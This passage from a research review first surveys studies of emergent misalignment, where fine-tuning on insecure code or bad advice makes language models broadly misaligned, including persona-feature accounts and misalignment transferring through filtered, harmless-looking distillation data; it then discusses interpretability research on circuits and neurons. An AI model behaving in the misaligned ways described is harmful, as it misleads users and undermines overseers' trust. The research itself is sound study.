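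One possible reason a broader rule fits medical examples better than a rule made for them is that the loss heavily penalises rare failures. Suppose the general solution always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow solution gives it 0.55 on 95% of the questions, but fails to recognise the other 5% as medical and gives it only 0.001 on those. The narrow solution's average probability is higher, at 0.52, but so is its loss, at 0.91. This explanation is a conjecture, and such failures may be too rare to matter because language models recognise medical questions easily.

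Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for better-behaved solutions without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned one model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. With 24 test questions, the alignment scores in some pairs differed by about 16 or 17 points out of 100, but these apparent alternatives were mostly noise from the small tests. With 200 or more questions, the largest difference was between 1.5 and about 4 points.

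This agrees with the findings of Soligo and colleagues but is only limited further evidence for them. The search covered only changes to the step size, for one model and one dataset, and a better-behaved run counted only if it also had the lower training loss. The narrow solution that Soligo and colleagues found has a higher loss, so it would not have counted even if a run had reached it.

### Does fine-tuning select a character?

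These measurements do not explain why a general tendency to behave badly is so easy to learn. A popular answer is that the model learned it in pretraining, from text by and about many kinds of people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic developed this idea in their *persona selection model* in 2026. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises how it applies to insecure code. On this account, insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on it shifts the model towards such characters, which also behave badly on other subjects.

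Suppose the odds are initially 1,000 to 1 in favour of the competent assistant, and each piece of insecure code is five times as probable from a malicious character as from the competent assistant. After five independent examples, the odds are 5⁵/1,000, or about 3 to 1, in favour of the malicious character. If the user has asked for insecure code to teach a class, the competent assistant would write it too, so the odds barely change. This explains why the reason for writing the code matters so much. Like other Bayesian accounts of training, this one doesn't imply that gradient descent calculates the odds.

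*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, identified an internal "toxic persona" feature that was active in every emergently misaligned model it examined. Strengthening or weakening the feature changed how misaligned a model was. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even about unrelated subjects, could reverse the misalignment.

Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave a model with 14 billion weights the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, differences in the model's internal activity had to come from the description. In each of four topics, four directions in that activity captured the main differences. The directions for different topics overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

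Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the structure to a model that had not undergone harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four topics caused more broad misalignment than the variety of the data or the sum of the separate topics' effects could explain. This would be expected if bad advice on several subjects counts as stronger evidence about the speaker than bad advice on one.

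These are good reasons to think that fine-tuning uses something the model already has. The evidence that it favours a malicious character over a narrow rule is weaker. Removing the structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so both the narrow and the broad behaviour seem to depend on it. The results for insecure code also fit the account poorly. The first training step on insecure code moved the model further towards misaligned answers than a step on the same code with an educational purpose, but a step on ordinary chat moved it further still. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code were no more misaligned than those trained on the educational version. Nadaf also extracted the structure from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so the structure may not have come from pretraining.

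Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace persona features back to human-written text. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. If the documents were the source of the persona, their content alone wasn't enough to elicit it, and the form of the examples also mattered.

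Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found the same thing when they rewrote advice as code and insecure code as advice, which reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They argue that fine-tuning affects a model's answer to a question more when the question is similar to the training data. To test this, they used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the centre of the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew worse answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

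A model that had simply become evil should behave badly at any distance. Li, Dai and colleagues checked this by instructing ordinary models to act evil. On average, their answers showed almost no relation to distance, although in one of the four models the correlation was −0.66, about as strong as after fine-tuning. The distance results also have weaknesses. The researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 before calculating the correlations, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. For three of their four datasets, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure code dataset did not show this pattern, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation.

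A second experiment is more direct evidence against a single misaligned character. Li, Dai and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing its own direction lowered them to 1.3%. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different datasets converge on the same direction, but this convergence seems to depend on the datasets having a similar format.

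Supporters of the persona account can reply that a model may shift towards a mixture of characters, and that the mixture may depend on the prompt. This is plausible but makes the account harder to test. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the resulting character should be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* suggests that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct, which would produce bad behaviour without selecting a particular character.

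Some of the misalignment may be a loss of earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written on a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some, although a good chemistry answer is hardly evidence of a malicious author.

### Experiments where the earlier candidates are known

Soligo and colleagues trained both the narrow and general solutions, so they could compare them. Their comparison shows which solution training favours and by what measures. It can't show that these were the only candidates, or when the general one became so easy to learn, because nobody has a list of the rules a large model learns in pretraining.

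Researchers can investigate whether misalignment after fine-tuning originates in pretraining by changing the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models that differed in their pretraining data, including one with extra text about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, including the models that had behaved better beforehand. These changes to the data did not remove whatever fine-tuning draws on, but it could still come from pretraining, because ordinary text contains plenty of human bad behaviour.

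Askin and colleagues gained more control by pretraining a small model on an artificial language. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as repeating the last item in a sequence or repeating the first. They trained the model to give answer 1 everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give answer 2 for one task on one topic. Because they had written the pretraining data, they knew how often the model had seen each answer.

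Answer 2 spread further to other topics on tasks that the model had learned well. For the easiest task, fine-tuning spread it to between 15% and 18% of cases on other topics, whether it made up 32.5% or 100% of the pretraining examples. For the hardest task, the figure rose from about 7% to 15% as that share increased. Earlier training on a rule can therefore affect how widely fine-tuning spreads it, but the effect depends on the task. Neither answer is harmful in itself, so the experiment is not evidence about malicious characters, but it does show that narrow fine-tuning can generalise broadly without one.

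Even the fine-tuning data can contain information that a human reader would miss. In another experiment, Askin and colleagues trained a well-behaved copy of the original model to match a misaligned model's probabilities for every possible next token. They used harmless prompts and filtered out misaligned responses, so someone reading the texts to work out which rules they supported would have found no bad behaviour. The copy's rate of misaligned answers still rose from 6.7% to 71.5%, but only to 31.8% when the prompts were mathematics problems.

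## Whether the candidate rules are real parts of the network

Nobody has a list of the rules a large language model has learned, and researchers disagree about whether such a list could exist. Some think a candidate rule is a circuit, a subset of the network's components that together carry out one identifiable computation. If so, researchers could locate each rule and watch it compete with other rules. Other researchers think "hypothesis" only describes a pattern in the network's answers, as it did when Krechevsky applied the word to rats, and that nothing in the weights has to match it.

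The 2020 essay *Zoom In*, by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, is a founding statement of the first view. It described how connected neurons in image classifiers form meaningful algorithms, including circuits that compute AND, OR or XOR of visual features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view philosophically in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. On their account, it therefore makes sense to ask how well a proposed explanation fits a given network. They also require explanations to be causal and falsifiable, so each proposed circuit has to survive specific tests.

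### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits from earlier research. Each was a set of connections between attention heads and layers of neurons in a transformer. Two were synthetic. Researchers had compiled them from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models:

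- The *indirect object* circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- The *greater-than* circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.
- The *induction* circuit in a small transformer continues repeated sequences.
- The *docstring* circuit in another small transformer predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

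To run a circuit alone, the researchers overwrote the signals on all other connections with signals from a similar sentence that lacked the key information. For example, they could replace 1973 with 1901, so that almost any later year would do. They then applied three strict tests:

1. *Equivalence.* The circuit alone and the full model should each score higher on about half of the inputs.
2. *Independence.* After the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
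3. *Minimality.* Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random, presumably useless path.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

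Some of these failures are less serious than they look, because the equivalence test measures how often the circuit does worse than the model, not by how much. A circuit that is always very slightly worse therefore fails. A pass is also weaker evidence than it seems, since it means only that the test detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss violations.

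The trained circuits did better on easier tests. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. However, the greater-than circuit could lose about half of its connections, and the indirect object circuit about a fifth, without noticeably worsening their match to the model. The earlier researchers had therefore found parts of the network that matter for the task, but had also included connections that were not needed.

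For the two GPT-2 circuits, overwriting the whole model did less damage than overwriting the circuit alone when the replacement signals came from similar sentences, but not when they were zeros. So how important a circuit appears in ablation experiments depends partly on what researchers replace its signals with.

It also depends on the units they use to describe the circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Their score was the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one, for example "does" over "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". They measured

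faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

where "nothing" is the score when every unit has its average value. A second measure, completeness, replaces "circuit alone" with "everything except the circuit". A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model prefers the correct verb by 5 points and has no preference when every unit is at its average. A circuit that scores 4.8 alone, and leaves a preference of 0.2 when it is the only part missing, has a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.04.

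About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures for held-out sentences of the same form. The circuit was about 100 times as large when described by the outputs of the neuron layers, which mix the activity of many neurons. How large a circuit appears can therefore depend on the units used to describe it. These results don't overturn those of Shi and colleagues, who used different models, tasks and tests.

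Searching for circuits can also produce false positives. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several popular methods likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and comparing it with explicit alternatives. They also ask whether the evidence could single out one explanation even in principle, since more data of the same kind won't help if two explanations fit a network equally well.

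Reading circuits directly from the weights can also be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a network's internal features have to share a limited number of dimensions, so two features that are never active together can end up with a large weight between them. Such a weight looks like part of a circuit on a diagram, but it is useless or even harmful to the model. In an earlier study of a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

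Researchers can locate a circuit correctly and still misdescribe it. *Zoom In* showed a car detector whose output seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and many researchers took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now calls this a misreading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, because no later neuron takes the supposed combination as input.

### Circuits as units of selection

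Evolution is a natural comparison if several circuits coexist and only some survive training. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) compares training with genetic programming, a method that scores computer programs, keeps the best and recombines them. On this account, a gradient step evaluates and selects features at the same time, because it strengthens the paths to features that correlate with the answer. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) attributes the variation to the random starting weights, with gradient descent then amplifying patterns that reduce the error.

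The comparison with evolution is exact in one simple case, where two features grow multiplicatively and compete to explain the same error. The equation for their growth is also a standard ecological model of two species living on one food supply. Each feature grows in proportion to its current size until no error remains, as a species grows in proportion to its numbers until the food runs out. In lazy training, features don't reproduce themselves in this way, so the evolutionary picture should suit rich training much better.

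CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, calls this picture "circuit Darwinism" and describes originally thinking of circuits as units of selection, which might even act to protect themselves from gradient descent. The picture came to seem less useful because its predictions vary greatly with what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious answers don't seem consistent with one another. The essay concludes that these apparent details are the real problem. The program-synthesis view has a similar gap, because it doesn't define when two networks run the same program.

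The small model that Singh and colleagues built to explain transient in-context learning can be described as selection among whole strategies or among their parts. In-context learning uses three lists of numbers, **a**, **b** and **c**, and the hybrid strategy that replaces it uses **d**, **b** and **c**. If selection acts on whole strategies, in-context learning dies out. If it acts on the lists, only **a** dies out, while **b** and **c** benefit from both strategies. The equations are the same under either description, so no experiment on this model could show which is correct.

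CarolusRenniusVitellius proposes finding circuit boundaries by looking for parts that training strengthens or removes as a group, because circuits "live together, die together". The essay calls this an incomplete synthesis. This method would put **b** and **c** in one unit and leave **a** and **d** separate, so neither strategy would count as a circuit.

A defender of circuit Darwinism could reply that the training equations sometimes determine the units of selection, so researchers don't have to choose them. In the modular addition networks that He and colleagues analysed, the frequencies in a neuron grow independently of one another, so each frequency is a separate unit. Wang and colleagues arrived at the same units without assuming them in advance. A weaker reply is that biologists learned a great deal from genes long before they knew what genes were made of.

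This reply is limited because the equations separate only while the weights are small, and in Singh and colleagues' model they don't separate at all. Circuit Darwinism may be literally true of some networks and have no definite meaning for others.

### One rule or many heuristics

Two candidate rules can compete only if each gives its own answers across a range of inputs. Language models may not use rules that complete for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found the circuits responsible for most of the basic arithmetic in several language models and examined the neurons in those circuits. The important neurons implemented simple heuristics, each of which recognises a pattern in the numbers and favours answers that match it. A combination of these heuristics explained most of the models' accuracy, and was already its main source early in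 training.

In an invented example, a model is given 47 + 38. One heuristic applies when the first number is between 45 and 49 and the second is between 35 and 39, and it makes answers from 80 to 88 more likely. Another applies when the last digits are 7 and 8, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Only 85 fits both, so the model answers correctly even though neither heuristic computes the sum.

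The networks that learn modular addition also combine many weak contributions. Each of their frequencies ranks the correct answer first for every pair of numbers, whereas a heuristic does not apply to most pairs. This is a difference of degree, because a heuristic that covered more and more cases would eventually count as a rule, with no obvious point at which it became one. But a network that relies on a set of heuristics should fail in patches, wherever too few of them apply, and a network that uses a single algorithm should not.

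Factual recall is similarly spread out. In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still interpret the separate paths that lead to the answer.

This result is part of a wider reassessment of single neurons in late 2026. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. For years, the standard view was that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts. Researchers on a 2023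 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model, even by the project's most generous measure.

Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. One neuron adds "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron appears to have two unrelated functions if we look only at its inputs, but it adds the same word in both cases. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

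*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict what they do in another Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92% of activations in each pass through the Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role or one dominant role, but some had several.

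testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts these results came from. The post argues that a theory proves its worth in novel situations, and suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This is a fair request. In the bracket networks, ablations that hardly affected familiar strings greatly changed the answers to unfamiliar ones, and a small rise in average loss could hide a similar effect.

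Finding single neurons with clear functions is good evidence that networks have real parts, but weaker evidence that those parts are candidate rules. The neurons behind the arithmetic heuristics have clear functions, but none of them carries out a general algorithm. Cammarata's examples also show why candidates are hard to count. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its final function has little in common with its first, but no detector replaced another at any stage.

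### Predicting learning without naming rules

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules. Simon and colleagues hope for a similar theory of deep learning, which they call *learning mechanics*. They point out that the architecture, data, loss and update rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is that so many quantities interact. They therefore aim to predict aggregate quantities, such as test performance or how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. They want accurate predictions of average behaviour rather than worst-case guarantees.

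Simon and colleagues don't deny that circuits exist. They compare their theory to physics and the study of circuits to biology, and expect the two to support each other. For instance, an account of how training changes the weights could better support claims about what the weights contain. They want to eventually derive every assumption about weights and dynamics from the basic description of training.

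They also want the theory to be explicit about where it fails, and they expect it to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. This is a problem for applying the theory to candidate rules, because most of the detailed evidence about these rules comes from small networks trained on handcrafted tasks.

A second limitation is that networks with the same aggregate statistics can follow different rules. A theory of average loss would not distinguish between the 100 copies of BERT, although some relied on a word-matching shortcut far more than others. The theory might still predict what share of them learn the shortcut, but only after someone had identified the shortcut, or at least the sentences that expose it.

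Some large laboratories have become less committed to explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to decompose models completely. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate real misbehaviour and newer models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. These reasons concern what to work on first and leave open whether a complete decomposition is possible.

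### Three standards of success

Researchers who disagree about circuits often expect different things from an explanation. Some want it to predict what happens when they change part of the network, some want it to predict answers to new kinds of input, and some want to derive the outcome from the equations of training. A claim can meet one of these standards and fail another:

| Claim | Predicts an intervention | Predicts answers to new inputs | Follows from the training equations |
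|---|---|---|---|
| Networks do modular addition by rotation at a few frequencies | Yes | Yes | Partly, for simplified networks |
| About 200 neurons control verb agreement | Yes | For sentences of the same form | No |
| Certain attention heads reveal which question rule a network uses | No | Somewhat | No |
| Loss and complexity set the balance between memorising and generalising in context | Not tested on internal parts | For unseen combinations of task number and training time | No |

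Each standard also has a weakness. An intervention can push a network into a state it never reaches by itself, so the result shows what the part can do rather than what it normally does. Predictions about new inputs can succeed by relying on a side effect of the rule, as with the attention patterns that predict a rule without carrying it out. A derivation can be correct but describe a network that nobody trains. Rotation in modular addition is convincing because all three kinds of evidence support it. No claim about a rule in a large language model has comparable support.

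The view that candidates are circuits would be hard to defend if a transformer switched cleanly between two rules on unfamiliar inputs, but thorough searches of its heads, neurons and combinations of neurons found no part that mattered more to one rule than to the other. The kernel methods that Turnbull and Simon analysed already behave roughly like this, as they generalise and later memorise without containing separate circuits. The same result in an ordinary transformer would be much stronger evidence against the view. The view would also be weaker if two descriptions of the same network made incompatible claims about its computation but passed every intervention test equally well.

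The opposing view, that "hypothesis" only summarises behaviour, would be hard to maintain if researchers could both predict and change which rule a network follows. They would identify a part of the network at an early checkpoint, before the behaviour appears, and use it to predict which rule each of many new networks will follow on unfamiliar inputs. Changing only that part would then make the networks follow the other rule without changing their answers on familiar inputs. Two existing experiments come close. Ding and colleagues made a chosen frequency survive by strengthening it before training, but a network gets the same sums whichever frequencies it uses. Ahuja and colleagues switched a network from one question rule to the other, but they had used some of the unfamiliar sentences to find the right heads.

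Learning mechanics makes no claim about individual rules, so only the failure of a claim it does make would count against it. One example would be two sets of training runs that matched on every quantity in the theory but consistently differed in test performance because one set had learned a shortcut. The theory's supporters could call this one of the special cases where they expect it to fail, unless they had specified those cases beforehand.
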